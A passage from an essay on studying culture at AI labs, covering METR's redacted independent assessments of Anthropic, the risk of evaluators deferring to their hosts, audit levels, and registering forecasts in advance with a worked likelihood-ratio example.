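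A researcher can learn a lot from 15 interviews about how a company works, but very little about how common an opinion is. If METR had chosen the 15 people at random and none had mentioned a particular problem, up to 18% of employees could still have had it, by the same calculation that gave 39% for six labs. METR presumably chose people for what they knew about research, so that limit doesn't apply.

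Readers also see less than the evaluators did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The researchers could still state their main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. Under the October terms, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes and can require redactions only in categories agreed beforehand.

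Access led to a different judgment from the company's. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but they thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders with only the public report would have found it hard to challenge the company on this.

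None of METR's published work measures culture. But a team with this access could easily apply the coding rules for the blueprint question, and Anthropic would have less reason to redact the findings about hiring and supervision, since most of them wouldn't help anyone train a rival model. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. We would learn more from asking the same questions at several labs each year than from a very deep study of one. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made a similar point about testing models, saying that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access.

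METR says that it doesn't take money from AI companies or donations from frontier labs' employees, but that it does use large amounts of free computing credit from the companies. A subtler risk is that evaluators who sit in an office for months come to see things as their hosts do. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision of banks and found that its staff were often too deferential to the banks.

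Brundage and colleagues sort audits of AI companies into four levels by how much the auditors must rely on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the top level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. An audit of a lab's culture in 2028 would therefore still depend partly on the lab's own account, and on its willingness to let auditors in.

### Registering predictions in advance

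Forecasters can also learn more from each lab by publishing detailed predictions before anything happens. Someone who decides in 2029 that growth changed Anthropic will find facts to fit. A prediction published in 2026 could be proved wrong if it specified the order of changes, for example that growth would first make supervision more formal, then change how the company selects people, and finally change the reasons people stay.

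Such predictions can distinguish between two theories even at a single lab. Suppose one forecaster thinks growth drives the changes and another thinks the listing does, and they register five events that are each 80% likely under the growth theory and 40% likely under the listing theory. Each event that happens favors the growth theory by 2 to 1. If all five happen and are independent, together they favor it by 32 to 1. But events at one lab are related. With a correlation of 0.5, the five count as about 1.7 independent events, which reduces the evidence to roughly 3 to 1.

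Anthropic's listing, and OpenAI's if it goes ahead in 2027, are obvious events to register predictions about. Forecasters should choose predictions that depend on different parts of the company, for example by using job advertisements, resignations and safety documents, because such predictions are less likely to come true or fail together. They should also publish the predictions that failed, since otherwise readers will hear mainly from the forecasters who happened to be right.
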